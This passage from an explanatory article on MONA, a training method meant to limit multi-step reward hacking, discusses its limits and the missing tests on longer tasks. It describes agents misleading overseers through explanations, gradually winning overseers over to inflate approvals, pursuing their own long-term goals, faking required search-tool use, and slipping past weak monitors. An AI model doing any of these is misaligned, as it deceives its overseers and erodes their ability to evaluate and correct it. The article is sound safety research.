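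An agent trained with MONA can learn plans that its overseer wouldn't have thought of. People can often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have come up with, and the agent can explain an unfamiliar plan before the overseer rates it. Explanations recover some of the lost ability, but they also increase single-step hacking because they make it easier to mislead the overseer.

Commercial pressure discourages developers from accepting any loss in performance. Ought wrote in 2022 that training a whole system on a global metric could almost always improve that metric, but that doing so gradually makes the parts impossible to understand separately. As a compromise, it proposed an AI business adviser that imitates decisions that look good in advance and uses a black-box forecast of long-term results only to choose between options that look about equally good. This limits how much errors in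 the forecast can distort the adviser's decisions, though the adviser still gets some reward for choosing options that the forecast overrates.

Outcomes can also influence the system through the overseer's training. A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' summary suggested letting a trusted but weaker model make the decisions, with advice from a stronger one. The team replied that if the weaker model learns from results, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger model suggests and will no longer constrain it.

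### A model that plans ahead anyway

A model trained on one step at a time may still plan further ahead. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Richard Ngo questioned the value of short-horizon training on related grounds in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues treat his concern as a limitation.

The mathematics supports part of the concern. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, and define an ordinary reward by

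$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a').$$

Substituting $R$ into the Bellman equation shows that $M(s,a)$ is the best expected return of each action. An agent that maximises the full return under $R$ therefore has the same optimal behaviour as a one-step agent trained on $M$. If planning far ahead helps to work out what the overseer will approve, it helps both agents.

This equivalence holds only if the agent cannot change the approvals. If it can gradually win the overseer over, a long-horizon agent gains from every later approval it inflates, while a one-step agent gains only from inflating the present one. The short horizon is therefore most useful where the agent can influence the overseer, which is also where it is hardest to keep the overseer's standard fixed.

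A model could also bring its own long-term goals to the training. It might reason about its situation and choose an action that commits its later selves to a plan. Farquhar and colleagues don't think this is inevitable, and they point out that the reinforcement learning wouldn't reward it. But if the training that makes a model useful also inclines it to plan this way, MONA gives the designer no direct way to remove that inclination.

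### Missing tests on longer tasks

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on then-current systems. They considered reward hacking still easy enough to detect and correct, and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. They warned that training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor misses.

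Reward hacking by agents has since become a larger subject. Wang and colleagues' April 2026 survey of reward hacking describes agents that call a search tool as required but then guess the answer without using the results. It lists MONA among the methods for addressing deception by agents.

The evidence for MONA has grown more slowly. Farquhar and colleagues said they had tried more realistic settings early in the project but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. They expected this to have become easier since, but the core team had moved on to other work and hoped others would run the tests. Heath's follow-up covers only the camera grid, and no later test on language-model agents appears to have been published. The published MONA experiments with language models use two-step episodes, whereas the video-editing agents that Zhao and colleagues trained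 could take up to 100 turns.
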